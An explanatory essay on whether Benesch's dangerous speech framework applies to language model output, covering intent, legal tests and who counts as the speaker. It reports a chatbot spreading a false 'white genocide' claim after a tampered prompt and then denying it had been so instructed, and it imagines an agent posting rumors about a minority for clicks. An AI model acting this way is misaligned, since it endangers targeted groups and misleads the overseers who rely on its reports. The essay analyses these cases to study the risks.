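# Applying the dangerous speech framework to language model outputs

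## What does the dangerous speech framework ask about a message?

Dangerous speech is any expression that can make its audience more likely to use violence against people from another group, or to condone such violence by others. Susan Benesch, a legal scholar, coined the term in the early 2010s after noticing that political, religious and cultural leaders in very different countries and periods talked in much the same way during the months and years before mass violence. She and her colleagues at the Dangerous Speech Project, which she founded, developed a framework for judging how dangerous a message is. An analyst looks at five elements: the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium.

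Benesch developed the framework with human propagandists in mind. People now read a lot of text written by language models, and it is unclear whether the same five elements can classify it. A model holds no office and belongs to no ethnic group, and it mostly answers one person at a time.

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Each piece of text it produces, called an output, depends on the user's prompt and on standing instructions from the provider, the company that trains the model or offers it to the public. Two people who type the same prompt can get different outputs, because the program usually draws each next word at random from a weighted set of likely candidates. The training text also affects the output, and a Toda Peace Institute report on using such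 models against online hate lists learning and amplifying human biases among their significant problems.

### What the definition covers

The fullest account of the framework is the Dangerous Speech Project's *Dangerous Speech: A Practical Guide* (2018). Benesch's *Dangerous Speech* (2023) draws on a 2021 version of the guide, which differs from the 2018 version mainly in a list of rhetorical patterns. The definition is the same in substance, and each part of it leaves something out.

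The dangerous speech framework is used to judge the risk that a message will lead to violence, not to establish that it caused a particular attack. People commit violence for many reasons, and often the attackers themselves cannot tell which ones mattered. Benesch and her colleagues therefore hold that nobody can generally know that a speech caused an attack, though they make an exception for people who kill under a credible threat of death. Anyone who calls a message dangerous is making an educated guess about its likely effect on other people. A court would want more than that, but an analyst can make the guess before anyone gets hurt.

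Under the framework, a message is dangerous if it can make its audience more likely to condone violence or commit it. Even in the largest massacres, only a small proportion of people, usually young men, do the killing. Their siblings, friends and teachers often approve or encourage them, and a message that persuades those people to condone violence raises the risk even if none of them commits it.

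Violence here means direct bodily harm. The project leaves out discrimination, social exclusion, incitement to self-harm and doxing (publishing someone's private details to harass or endanger them). It does so because physical violence is easier to measure and agree on, not because it considers these other harms trivial. This is a large omission for language models, since a chatbot that encourages a despairing user to commit suicide may do terrible harm that the definition does not cover.

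The target must also be a group defined by a characteristic that matters to the audience, usually race, religion or class. Occupation can qualify, as when speakers turn people against journalists, but attending the same school would not. Attacks on individuals normally don't count unless the individual stands for a group, which outsiders can easily miss. Before Kenya's 2013 elections, a monitor collecting dangerous speech flagged the sentence "I hate Raila", about the presidential candidate Raila Odinga, a leader of the Luo ethnic group. Benesch objected that the sentence was about one man, not a group. The monitor answered that anyone who said this in Kenya at that moment was also saying that they hated the Luo.

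A footnote in the 2018 guide limits "speech" to human communication, which, read strictly, would exclude a program's output. But the same guide allows the source of a message to be a company or a government, and it defines dangerous speech by its effect on the audience. The footnote looks more like an assumption nobody had reason to question in 2018 than a considered decision about machines.

### The five elements

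An analyst considers each element of the framework in turn, asking whether it makes the message more dangerous and by how much, and then judges whether the message as a whole would make people more willing to commit or condone violence. The Dangerous Speech Project wants the analyst to know the language, culture and social conditions very well, or to have advisers who do.

A message can be dangerous even if it looks harmless, because speakers often use jargon or code that their own side understands and the target group does not. This coded language binds insiders together and lets the speaker deny the meaning later. Analysts also look for hallmarks, which are rhetorical patterns that recur in dangerous speech across conflicts.

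The audience has to be susceptible. Even the most inflammatory text is unlikely to move people who have no related fear or grievance. Economic hardship, alienation, unresolved collective trauma, norms of obedience or an atmosphere already full of frightening rumors can all make people more susceptible. Most messages reach a mixed audience, and analysts try to predict the effect on its most susceptible members, not on the average reader. A message can be dangerous even if it influences only one person. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people when he bombed a government building in Oklahoma in 1995, took part of his motivation and guidance from *The Turner Diaries*, a racist novel whose characters carry out a similar attack.

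Context covers history and institutions. A warning about another group is more inflammatory where the two groups have already fought or compete for land or water. Law can have the same effect. A hostile sermon about the Ahmadi, a religious minority, is more inflammatory in Pakistan because the law treats their beliefs as blasphemous and the state has already shown it will not protect them.

A message is more dangerous when its speaker has influence, the capacity to make an audience accept it. Influence may come from office, charisma, fame or control over resources the audience needs. Family members and trusted friends can also be highly influential because they are close to the audience. In some cases the person who matters is a second speaker, who passes on and often distorts what someone else produced. In other cases, nobody knows who the speaker is.

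Analysts judge a medium by how many people it reaches, how often it repeats the message, how much the audience trusts it and what other sources that audience has. Language matters too. Kenyans told Benesch that they heard a message in English or Kiswahili with their heads, but in their mother tongue with their hearts. Myanmar is the guide's main example of a medium with no competitors. In 2012 only 1.1 percent of its people had internet access. Four years later half of them had a mobile phone, and for many Facebook was effectively the internet. The administrator of a village that had banned Muslims from staying overnight told *The New York Times* that Facebook was the source of "true information".

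### The hallmarks

The 2018 guide lists five hallmarks of dangerous speech. One is dehumanization, which presents the target group as something other than human, so that its suffering seems to matter less. The Khmer Rouge, whose soldiers killed more than a million Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, described its enemies as microbes and a sickness.

Accusation in a mirror goes further by making killing seem necessary, not merely acceptable. The speaker accuses the target group of planning the violence that the speaker hopes to bring about, so killing them looks like self-defense. The name comes from an anonymous propaganda manual found in Butare, Rwanda, after the 1994 genocide. In November 1992, the Rwandan politician Léon Mugesera told a Hutu crowd that their enemies' only aim was to exterminate them. The crowd understood these enemies to be the Tutsi. The genocide began seventeen months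 later, and Hutus killed at least 500,000 Tutsi.

A message can describe a threat to the group's integrity or purity without predicting a physical attack. In 1931, the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* printed a cartoon of a sliced apple containing a worm with a stereotypically Jewish face, and the caption blamed the Jews for whatever was rotten. A closely related claim is that outsiders are attacking the group's women and girls. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1921, white mobs destroyed the homes of Black residents after a report that Black men had assaulted white women.

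The remaining hallmark is questioning in-group loyalty. The speaker attacks members of the audience's own group for not being hostile enough to the target group, which the message may not mention. For example, in December 1990 the Rwandan newspaper *Kangura* published the "Hutu Ten Commandments", which called Hutus traitors if they formed romantic or business relationships with Tutsi.

In her 2023 list, Benesch replaces loyalty with coded language. One of her examples comes from South Sudan, where "MTN", the name of a phone company with the slogan "Everywhere you go", became a slur against the Dinka, whose rivals accuse them of invading other groups' lands. The change matters little because the project never meant the list to be exhaustive.

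No single hallmark is necessary or sufficient to make a message dangerous, although Benesch and her colleagues report that every example of dangerous speech they have found contains at least one. That finding deserves some caution because they drew the patterns from speech that came before outbreaks of violence. Studying such speech is a good way to learn what the rhetoric looks like, but researchers can learn little from it about how often the same rhetoric circulates without violence following.

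### What every case requires

The Dangerous Speech Project always requires only two of the five elements, inflammatory content and a susceptible audience. A message can be dangerous even if the speaker is anonymous, as with a printed flyer, or has no influence with the audience.

This is probably the framework's most important rule for anyone applying it to machines. A language model may turn out to be a weak speaker, a very odd one, or not a speaker in any ordinary sense. That would make its output less dangerous but would not exclude it from the category of dangerous speech, because a message can fall anywhere between not dangerous at all and very dangerous.

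How dangerous a message is matters, even below the most extreme level, because the effects add up. Once people accept a moderately dangerous message, a worse one seems less shocking, and the ordinary social barriers to violence weaken. A witness before the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda compared the broadcasts of the radio station RTLM to petrol spread little by little through a country until one day it can all be set on fire. How much RTLM contributed to the violence is disputed. Benesch adds that people who are not persuaded by dangerous speech may still go along with it to stay in good standing, because hearing it repeatedly can lead them to conclude that everyone around them accepts it.

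Nobody can draw up a list of dangerous words, because the same sentence can be benign in one setting and inflammatory in another. An analyst therefore considers who spread a message, to whom and when, as well as what it says.

### Influence is not a sixth element

In its short summary, the Dangerous Speech Project treats influence as something that speakers have, through status or charisma, and that media have, for instance when one outlet is an audience's only source of news. A common version of the framework mistakenly lists influence as a sixth criterion, separate from the other five. This counts influence twice and gives extra weight to something the framework treats as optional.

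The confusion is understandable, because related tests do have six parts. Benesch's early tests for incitement to genocide had six, and one version listed the speaker's influence separately. The Rabat test, a United Nations threshold test for incitement to hatred, also has six factors, which the Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech* gives as context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood of harm. An analyst who mixes these lists with the dangerous speech framework will add legal requirements that the framework doesn't have.

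### From a test for genocide to the current framework

The framework began as a tool for judges. In *Vile Crime or Inalienable Right* (2008), Benesch tried to define incitement to genocide, which the 1948 Genocide Convention covers in seven words. The *Practical Guide* misdates the article to 2003, but it appeared in 2008 in volume 48 of the *Virginia Journal of International Law*. Benesch thanked the journal in a post of the same title on the law blog Opinio Juris on 17 April 2008.

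Courts had been contradicting one another. Mugesera had moved to Canada, and when the government tried to deport him for his speech, a federal appeals court described him in 2003 as a "fervent supporter of democracy". Two years later, the Supreme Court of Canada found that the same speech was incitement to genocide. Benesch proposed that judges ask whether a speech had a reasonable possibility of leading to genocide when and where the speaker gave it. Judges would not have to show that the speech caused the killing, or decide how many months may pass between the two.

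Benesch gives the example of a person who stands in Times Square and shouts the most inflammatory lines from Rwandan radio. The speech is direct and public, and the speaker may want genocide, but none would follow because the speaker has no authority over New Yorkers and nobody has primed them. Benesch concluded that anyone can produce hate speech, but only certain people in certain circumstances can incite genocide. She wrote six questions to identify those circumstances, and thought a court could convict only if it answered all six against the speaker. She also kept the existing legal requirement of specific intent.

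A year later, *The New Law of Incitement to Genocide* (Benesch, 2009) still listed six factors but used them less strictly, as a guide for evaluation. Benesch considered genocide more likely when all six were present. She separated the speaker's influence from the audience's capacity to kill, and she no longer listed earlier similar messages as a separate factor.

The larger change came when Benesch turned from punishing speech to preventing violence. In *Countering Dangerous Speech*, a 2014 working paper for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, she conceded that her guidelines might be too imprecise to define a crime. She now listed five factors that could contribute to a message's danger, without singling out any as essential. She considered a message most dangerous when listeners understood it as a call to violence. She excluded violence by individuals from the paper's scope. Washington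 Monthly reported a different rule, that at least two of the five indicators must hold, without specifying which two. The 2018 guide, which replaced a 2013 document, names two that must always be present and also covers lone attackers.

Set side by side, the 2008 test and the current framework differ in almost every line:

| 2008 test for incitement to genocide | Current framework |
|---|---|
| Listeners understand the speech as a call to genocide | Inflammatory content is enough, with or without a call |
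| The speaker has authority or influence over the audience | Influence adds danger, but an unknown speaker can suffice |
| The audience has the capacity to commit genocide | The audience must be susceptible, and condoning violence counts |
| The target group has recently suffered violence | Past violence is one aspect of context among several |
| Contrasting views have disappeared or become unsafe to express | A lack of credible alternatives makes a medium more persuasive |
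| The speaker dehumanizes the victims or accuses them of plotting genocide | Hallmarks guide the analyst, and no particular one is necessary |
| The audience has already heard similar messages | Repetition and earlier messages raise the danger by degrees |
| The speaker specifically intends genocide, as the crime itself requires | Intent has no place in the definition |

The Times Square speaker shows how much the definition has loosened. In a footnote to the 2008 article, Benesch granted that such a person might conceivably incite a lesser form of violence, such as murder. That possibility was irrelevant then because the harm in question was genocide. Under the current definition, one susceptible passer-by could be enough to put the speech somewhere on the scale.

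Loosening the test made sense because its new purpose was to help monitors notice trouble early, whereas the strict version was meant to keep people from being imprisoned for ugly opinions. The Dangerous Speech Project does not want governments to criminalize dangerous speech or censors to suppress it. Using the framework to block text automatically would again attach a penalty to the criteria, even though Benesch relaxed them for early warning.

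### Dangerous speech and hate speech

Benesch used to describe dangerous speech as a subset of hate speech, as she did in an interview with Rukmini S. for *The Hindu*. The notice for her Oxford Internet Institute seminar, *Dangerous Speech and New Methods for Prevention* (2013), describes it the same way. The Dangerous Speech Project now treats the two as categories that only partly overlap.

Hate speech has no settled definition. Roughly, it means vilifying people because of an identity they share, such as race or religion, but it is unclear whether the speaker must feel hatred, try to spread it, or make the victims feel hated. In 2019 the United Nations adopted a definition that covers "pejorative" language about a group without explaining the word, and Benesch considers this definition vague and overbroad. Dangerous speech is defined by a harm that nearly everyone wants to prevent, so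 its definition avoids the uncertainty about emotions.

Dangerous speech also does much of its harm indirectly, by turning an audience against people who may never hear the message, whereas hate speech is best known for hurting the people it describes. *Hate and Harm* (Frischlich, 2023) cites a large German survey in which a third of those who had experienced hate speech reported emotional distress and 17 percent reported depression. The distinction is not sharp. Frischlich also describes an experiment in which uncivil comments about minorities gave readers a more negative attitude toward the group, the kind of indirect effect that interests Benesch.

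Fear most clearly separates dangerous speech from hate speech. According to The Markup's *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (2023), which introduces Benesch's work, fear often leads to mass violence more than hate speech does. A person can report that the community across the river is stockpiling weapons without using a hateful word, and the neighbors may decide to attack first. Such messages may also spread further than openly hateful ones, because people who are sincerely alarmed share them without wishing to hurt anyone. In India, mobs killed 33 people between January 2017 and July 2018 as false rumors of child kidnappers spread. A language model can write a calm warning of this kind as easily as a rant, and a filter that looks for slurs and contempt would not catch it.

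## Does it matter that a language model has no intent?

A politician who tells a crowd that its neighbors are planning a massacre usually wants to provoke a reaction, whereas a language model produces the same sentence because its training and a prompt made those words likely. An objector could say that Benesch's framework therefore doesn't apply to language models, because dangerous speech is a kind of urging, urging requires intent, and a program has none.

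Benesch, of the Dangerous Speech Project, wrote in 2023 that the category of dangerous speech is based on the specific harm that speech inspires, not on its content alone or the intent of those who spread it. An analyst therefore doesn't have to establish anyone's intent to apply the framework. Most laws against incitement, by contrast, do require intent.

Benesch designed this rule for human speakers, not machines. She needed it because well-meaning people spread so much dangerous speech. One of the rumors behind the Indian lynchings was a WhatsApp clip from 2017 that looked like security footage of a child's kidnapping. A Pakistani charity had staged the scene to raise awareness of child abduction, and in the full video the child comes home safely. Somebody cut the ending and the charity's name. The charity wanted to protect children, and as far as anyone can tell, so did most of the frightened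 people who forwarded the clip. The Dangerous Speech Project also describes people who help spread harmful content online to gain followers or advertising money, rather than out of hatred or conviction. An analyst who required malice would have to exclude much of the speech the framework is meant to cover.

These cases are an imperfect comparison, because a frightened person who forwards a rumor without malice still means to warn somebody, and a model may not mean even that. The philosophy of language that the framework draws on helps explain why this difference doesn't matter either.

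### Austin on saying and doing

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the British philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished several acts that a speaker performs at once. When a man says "Shoot her!", he utters words with a certain meaning, which Austin called the locutionary act. In saying them, he also orders or urges his listener to shoot, which is the illocutionary act. If his words persuade the listener, he has also performed a perlocutionary act, which means he has brought about an effect by speaking. Whether the man gave an order depends largely on what he meant and how his listener took it. But Austin noted that speakers often fail to produce the effects they intend and produce effects they didn't intend.

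A footnote in the Dangerous Speech Project's 2018 guide describes dangerous speech as communication with "perlocutionary force", the capacity to bring about a response in an audience. Because this description concerns effects, an analyst can leave open whether a chatbot that produces the sentence "They are stockpiling weapons across the river" has warned anybody in the full sense. If a reader believes the sentence and fetches a machete, the effect is the same whether or not the chatbot intended a warning.

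Intent still matters in one way, because the intentions that readers attribute to a language model can affect how much it influences them. A warning frightens people partly because they assume that somebody had a reason to give it. Readers who think of a chatbot as a text generator may dismiss its warning, while those who think of it as a well-informed observer with no side in the conflict may believe it more than they would believe a politician. So an analyst has to find out what intentions the audience attributes to the model, which surveys and experiments can show without settling what the model really intends.

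### Three legal tests that do need intent

The Rabat test comes from a plan of action that a group of experts adopted in Rabat, Morocco, in 2012. It interprets a treaty rule that obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. A court applying the test considers six factors:

- context, meaning the social and political conditions when the speaker spoke
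- the speaker's status, especially with the audience in question
- intent, for which negligence and recklessness are not enough
- content and form, including how direct and provocative the speech was
- extent, which covers reach, publicity and the size of the audience
- the likelihood of harm, including how imminent it was

The Rabat Plan of Action's test sets a threshold for criminal punishment, and speech must meet all six of its parts. Most of them would be familiar to anyone who has used Benesch's dangerous speech framework. Extent may matter less for chatbots, but a model on its own cannot satisfy the intent requirement, so it cannot meet the test.

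Direct and public incitement to genocide has an even stricter intent requirement. When the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda convicted the mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu in 1998, it held that an inciter must intend to provoke others to commit genocide and must personally share the aim of destroying the group. Benesch kept this requirement in her 2008 test.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the leading US case, the Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Courts read "directed to" as requiring intent. The likelihood requirement resembles Benesch's approach, although she does not require imminence.

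A model's lack of intent does not give immunity to the people who use it. Someone who has a model write fifty versions of a kidnapping rumor and then posts them in village chat groups has the intent a prosecutor would need to prove. Intent is missing when the text is dangerous but neither the user nor the provider, the two obvious candidates for speaker, wanted it to be.

### Looking for a human behind the machine

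Two proposals try to close that gap. In *Of Code and Consequence*, Naman Anand considers how the International Criminal Court could prosecute incitement to genocide that AI has produced or amplified. Article 25(3)(e) of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, makes it a crime to incite genocide directly and publicly. Anand explains that incitement is public when it addresses the public at large through mass communication, and direct when it calls for crimes against a specific group. Prosecutors don't have to show that genocide followed. But a reply that one user reads in private may not count as public. The court can also try only natural persons, so neither a model nor the company that provides it can be a defendant. At the Rome conference in 1998, states rejected a French-led proposal to let the court try organizations such as companies.

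Anand would hold people liable mainly through command responsibility, which makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. That would be much easier to prove than a wish to destroy a people. Anand thinks courts could hold the operators of narrow systems liable, since these systems work within limits that people set. More autonomous systems would require more proof of human control. For these, Anand suggests borrowing from company law the practice of "piercing the corporate veil", in which a court sets aside a company's separate identity and holds the people behind it liable. The people behind an AI system would similarly be liable for failures of care, programming or monitoring.

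The precedents are less helpful than Anand hopes. The article's boldest claim is that merely installing and launching a system that commits genocide could make a person liable. This claim rests on a passage from the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Tadić* appeal about a different question, when a state controls an armed group. Other cases Anand discusses support the opposite conclusion. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction of Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops had committed crimes in a country where he was not present. Anand accepts that expecting developers to foresee everything a system does might be excessive. Anand also takes from *Delalić* the rule that creating or licensing a system is not enough for liability without demonstrable control over it.

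Command responsibility requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A program without genocidal intent cannot commit incitement to genocide, so its operator has no underlying crime to answer for. Anand suggests that machines with built-in moral rules would have *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law requires, but doesn't explain how following rules would give a program one. The article is more convincing about why the present law would fail. The court has little money, depends on states that often refuse to cooperate, and has no agreed standard for responsibility when AI is involved. Anand wants states to consider amending the statute.

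Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that liability for what AI programs do should not depend on finding actual intent. They assume that current programs lack intentions in the human sense, and worry that rules based on intention might let the people who use these programs escape liability. They compare a program to a legal agent, who acts on behalf of a principal responsible for the results. Under their approach, the law would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would judge the people who designed, trained and deployed it by whether they took reasonable care.

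Injury law already treats people who know that harm is substantially certain as if they intended it, and contract law infers intentions from what a reasonable person would have understood. Human speakers get more protection in some cases. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for threats must show that the speaker had some awareness of their threatening character. Otherwise, Justice Elena Kagan argued, people would hold back lawful speech for fear of punishment. Ayres and Balkin reply that this concern doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They grant that listeners have a right to receive information, but defamation law doesn't excuse a malicious speaker just because the audience wanted to hear the lie.

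Kagan's worry about self-censorship still applies indirectly, because a model's provider can be intimidated even though the program cannot. A company that had to pay for careless outputs might make its model refuse every question about an ethnic conflict, including questions from journalists and from people trying to find out whether they are in danger. In *AI and the First Amendment*, Barthold (2026) raises a related concern about government power and prefers treating AI output as speech to letting the government determine what a model may produce.

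In Ayres and Balkin's example of defamation, a user asks a model for a list of somebody's crimes and the model invents some. If that person is a public figure, American law requires actual malice, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for actual malice in a model, and they would treat the output like a defective product. A court would ask how carefully the designers chose training material, filtered outputs, tested the system and warned users. A human who publishes the output does have intentions, so ordinary defamation law would apply with small adjustments. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), however, describes a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice in the activist Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google.

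Ayres and Balkin's approach resembles Benesch's because both rely on what an informed outsider could foresee. But Ayres and Balkin use this to decide who should pay, while Benesch uses it to judge how worried to be. So a text can be dangerous speech even if every company involved took all reasonable care.

### Can a model mean anything?

The argument so far has assumed that models have no intent, which some philosophers and lawyers would dispute. The case for this assumption goes back to Paul Grice, who argued in 1957 that a speaker means something by an utterance only if the speaker intends to affect an audience partly by getting the audience to recognize that intention. It is hard to find such an intention in a program that predicts the next word. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues made a similar case in a 2021 article quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech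 rights?* They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probability, "without any reference to meaning", and denied that there is any communicative intent behind its output.

A further difficulty is that asserting something normally means vouching for it. If the claim turns out to be false, others can blame the speaker or stop trusting them. A model has no reputation that it cares about, although its provider does.

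On the other side, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that to have beliefs and goals is to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and goals. For example, a person playing against a chess computer should assume that it wants to protect its queen. On this view, the inner workings matter less than the pattern of behavior. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take a similar approach to law. They cite experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted in pursuing goals and developed their own strategies. They argue that courts should weigh a set of factors and treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the system a legal person.

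Gervais and Nay have a point about agents. The 2021 description is much more accurate for a program that completes sentences than for one that tries a second approach after the first fails. But persistence shows that an agent has something like an aim, which may have nothing to do with violence. An agent told to bring visitors to a website could post rumors about a minority because rumors attract clicks. It would resemble the people who post such rumors for money, and its posts would be just as dangerous.

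Classifying outputs does not require settling the dispute over intent. Even Bender and her colleagues accept that people mistake the output of these systems for meaningful text, and that is enough for the output to affect them.

### How the American cases stand

In US lawsuits over chatbots, plaintiffs have used the lack of human intent against the defendant, although it would help the defendant in an incitement case. They argue that without human intent, a chatbot's output is not speech, so the First Amendment does not protect it.

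In the best-known suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia argued that AI output is speech only if it reflects a human's intent to express a message. Her lawyers cited an old case in which the judges doubted that a talking cat named Blackie had free speech rights. Character Technologies called the comparison misplaced.

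On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense for the time being, according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025). She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it wasn't. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, criticized even this limited ruling. No higher court reviewed the question, because the families suing Character.AI settled in January 2026, as Legal Newsline reported.

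A widow's suit against OpenAI may get further. It alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned. In October the widow told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI. Columbia Journalism Review found in July that courts had given no definitive guidance on whether chatbot output is speech, and the parties in this suit still dispute the question.

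AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* points out that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most injury claims would probably fail unless the plaintiffs could meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement. Because that test requires intent, courts could protect a model's output as speech but almost never treat it as incitement, even when somebody gets hurt. Whether or not this is good constitutional law, it would have very little bearing on how dangerous the output is.

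### What an analyst loses without intent

The arguments above don't answer a better objection to the effect-based reading. Even if intent is no part of the definition, it is evidence of what the speaker will do next. A man who wants a massacre will probably give his speech again next week, changing the words if the crowd doesn't respond and going further if it does, whereas a man who repeated the same rumor in a panic may stop as soon as somebody corrects him. The two speeches could be identical, but an analyst would be right to worry more about the first, because the effects of dangerous speech add up and the speaker's next actions are therefore part of the danger.

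The Council of Europe's *Intermediate* guidance on hate speech says that a human speaker's intent can be extremely hard to determine. It recommends looking at the speaker's past actions toward the targeted group, how the speaker selected the audience, and how the speaker reacted afterward. An assessor looking at a single model output has almost none of this evidence. The model did not choose its reader, and although it may apologize if the reader objects, the apology does not indicate what it will tell the next reader.

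An analyst can replace some of the missing evidence by testing the model. In one respect this evidence is better, because the analyst can send the same prompt a thousand times, whereas nobody could have made Léon Mugesera repeat his 1992 speech to see how often he would call for killing. The analyst can also translate the prompt, change the target group, or write as a frightened villager in one run and a student in the next. The share of dangerous replies shows how readily the model repeats such speech, and differences between the replies to each imagined reader show how it adapts. To test for escalation, the analyst can hold a long conversation, agree with each hostile claim, and see whether the next one is worse.

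Sampling has limits that are easy to calculate. Suppose that 300 independent runs produce no dangerous reply. If the true rate of such replies is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 1 percent. The analyst can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is under 1 percent. If a million people send similar prompts, a rate of 1 percent still means 10,000 dangerous replies. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take roughly 300,000 clean runs, and they would cover only the prompts that the analyst thought of.

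An analyst can learn more from a chatbot's instructions than from any number of samples. If a company has told its chatbot to describe a minority as a threat whenever a user mentions crime, a person has put the intent in writing, and the chatbot will probably keep producing such descriptions until somebody changes the instruction. The provider's behavior can also replace some of what the Council of Europe looks for in a speaker. An analyst can check whether the company fixed similar problems before, which users it chose to offer the model to, and what it did after a complaint. Outsiders often cannot see the instructions, so the company may be the only party able to make the best assessment.

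A model's behavior is still less stable than a person's intent. A person's hatred of a group tends to last, whereas a provider can change a model's behavior overnight with an update. A test result therefore applies only to the version and instructions tested. If the system remembers a user's earlier conversations, a tester with a fresh account may never see the replies that user gets. An analyst can know a model's general habits far better than any demagogue's and still have little idea what it will tell an angry user after months of nightly conversations.

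## Who is the speaker when a model writes the words?

A company trains a chatbot's model and writes its instructions, the user types the prompts, and somebody else may pass the replies on. A user who talks to the chatbot every night probably still thinks of it as one speaker with a name and a manner. Most people who try to decide which of these is the speaker want to know whom to blame.

The speaker element of Benesch's framework helps an analyst estimate how readily an audience will accept a message. If a bishop and a stranger both warn that the people across the river are stockpiling weapons, the congregation will probably believe the bishop, even if the stranger made up the story and deserves all the blame. So an analyst looking at a model's output needs to know whom readers think they are hearing from and how much they trust that source.

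### Sources the framework already allows

The Dangerous Speech Project's 2018 guide counts organizations and governments as speakers, and says governments speak through their laws as well as their statements. Its example is Russia's ban on giving minors "homosexual propaganda", which the project thinks endangers LGBTQ people by vilifying their existence. Many people draft, amend and vote on a law, but the public reads it as the view of the state. Readers could similarly take the output of a company's chatbot as the view of the company.

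The source may also be unknown. According to the Dangerous Speech Project's *What is Dangerous Speech?*, anonymity sometimes makes a speaker more influential, perhaps because readers who can't identify the speaker can't find a motive to distrust. The guide also mentions that one message may come from several sources at once, but it doesn't explain how to combine their influence, and that gap matters for chatbots.

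A second speaker passes on somebody else's message. The guide's first example is whoever shortened the Pakistani charity's film about kidnapping and turned it into an accusation against people in India, where WhatsApp had 200 million users. An analyst couldn't judge the danger by examining the charity's influence, because viewers didn't know the charity was involved. They knew the friend or relative who had sent the clip, and they thought it was neutral security camera footage.

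The other example involved no distortion of the message. In November 2017, President Donald Trump retweeted several violent videos shared by Jayda Fransen, deputy leader of the British far-right group Britain First. The title of one said a "Muslim migrant" had beaten up a Dutch boy on crutches, and the Dutch embassy in Washington replied that the attacker was not a Muslim migrant. Fransen had 52,776 followers and Trump had more than 42 million, nearly 800 times as many. The retweets enlarged the audience, and the Dangerous Speech Project argues that a president's endorsement also made an extremist message more legitimate. That second effect belongs to the speaker element.

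### Five candidates and three roles

A model's output has at least five possible speakers: the model itself, the persona (the name and manner under which readers meet the model), the provider, the user who wrote the prompt, and anyone who reposts the reply. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a good example because it has publicly replied to users from its account on the social network X.

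In *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles, which one person usually fills in ordinary conversation. The animator is the "talking machine" that produces the sounds. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what is said. When an interpreter translates a president's speech, the interpreter is the animator, the president is the principal, and the author may be a speechwriter.

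With a chatbot, the roles separate further. The app or account that delivers the reply is the animator. The model picks the words, but the sentiments may come from the user's prompt or the provider's instructions, so several parties may share the author's role. There may be no principal. *Authorship and ChatGPT* (van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker, 2024) argues that ChatGPT is not an author, partly because it cannot take responsibility for its texts. But Goffman's scheme assigns that responsibility to the principal. A speechwriter can be the author of a speech without agreeing with it or having to answer for it.

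In *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026) argue that the user is the principal for academic papers, because the scholar decides which parts of a draft to keep and then takes responsibility for them. They also allow several parties to share a role. In their example, the BBC became a principal in a lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman when it cut a remark about a corrupt American president before broadcasting it. Neither case fits an automatic reply on X very well, since the user who tags Grok doesn't see the reply before everyone else does, and no editor at xAI approves it.

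Goffman also noticed in 1981 that people speak through characters, as parents do for dolls, teddy bears and toy robots. A chatbot's persona is a similar character, but while a child can see the parent speaking, a chatbot's reader sees only the character and comes to trust or distrust it over months of use. The persona can therefore matter a lot for the speaker element, even if it is not a real person.

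### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that there is a campaign to exterminate the country's white minority. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked Grok for a shortstop's statistics.

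xAI explained the next day that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's rules. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process, and it promised new checks on employees. The company reversed the change and published the prompt. It did not say what had happened to the people involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out. No regulator appears to have acted on the May replies alone.

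According to eWeek, when someone asked xAI's chatbot whether it was programmed to discuss "white genocide", it answered no, which contradicts xAI's own account. An analyst should not rely on a chatbot's description of its instructions to find the cause of its output.

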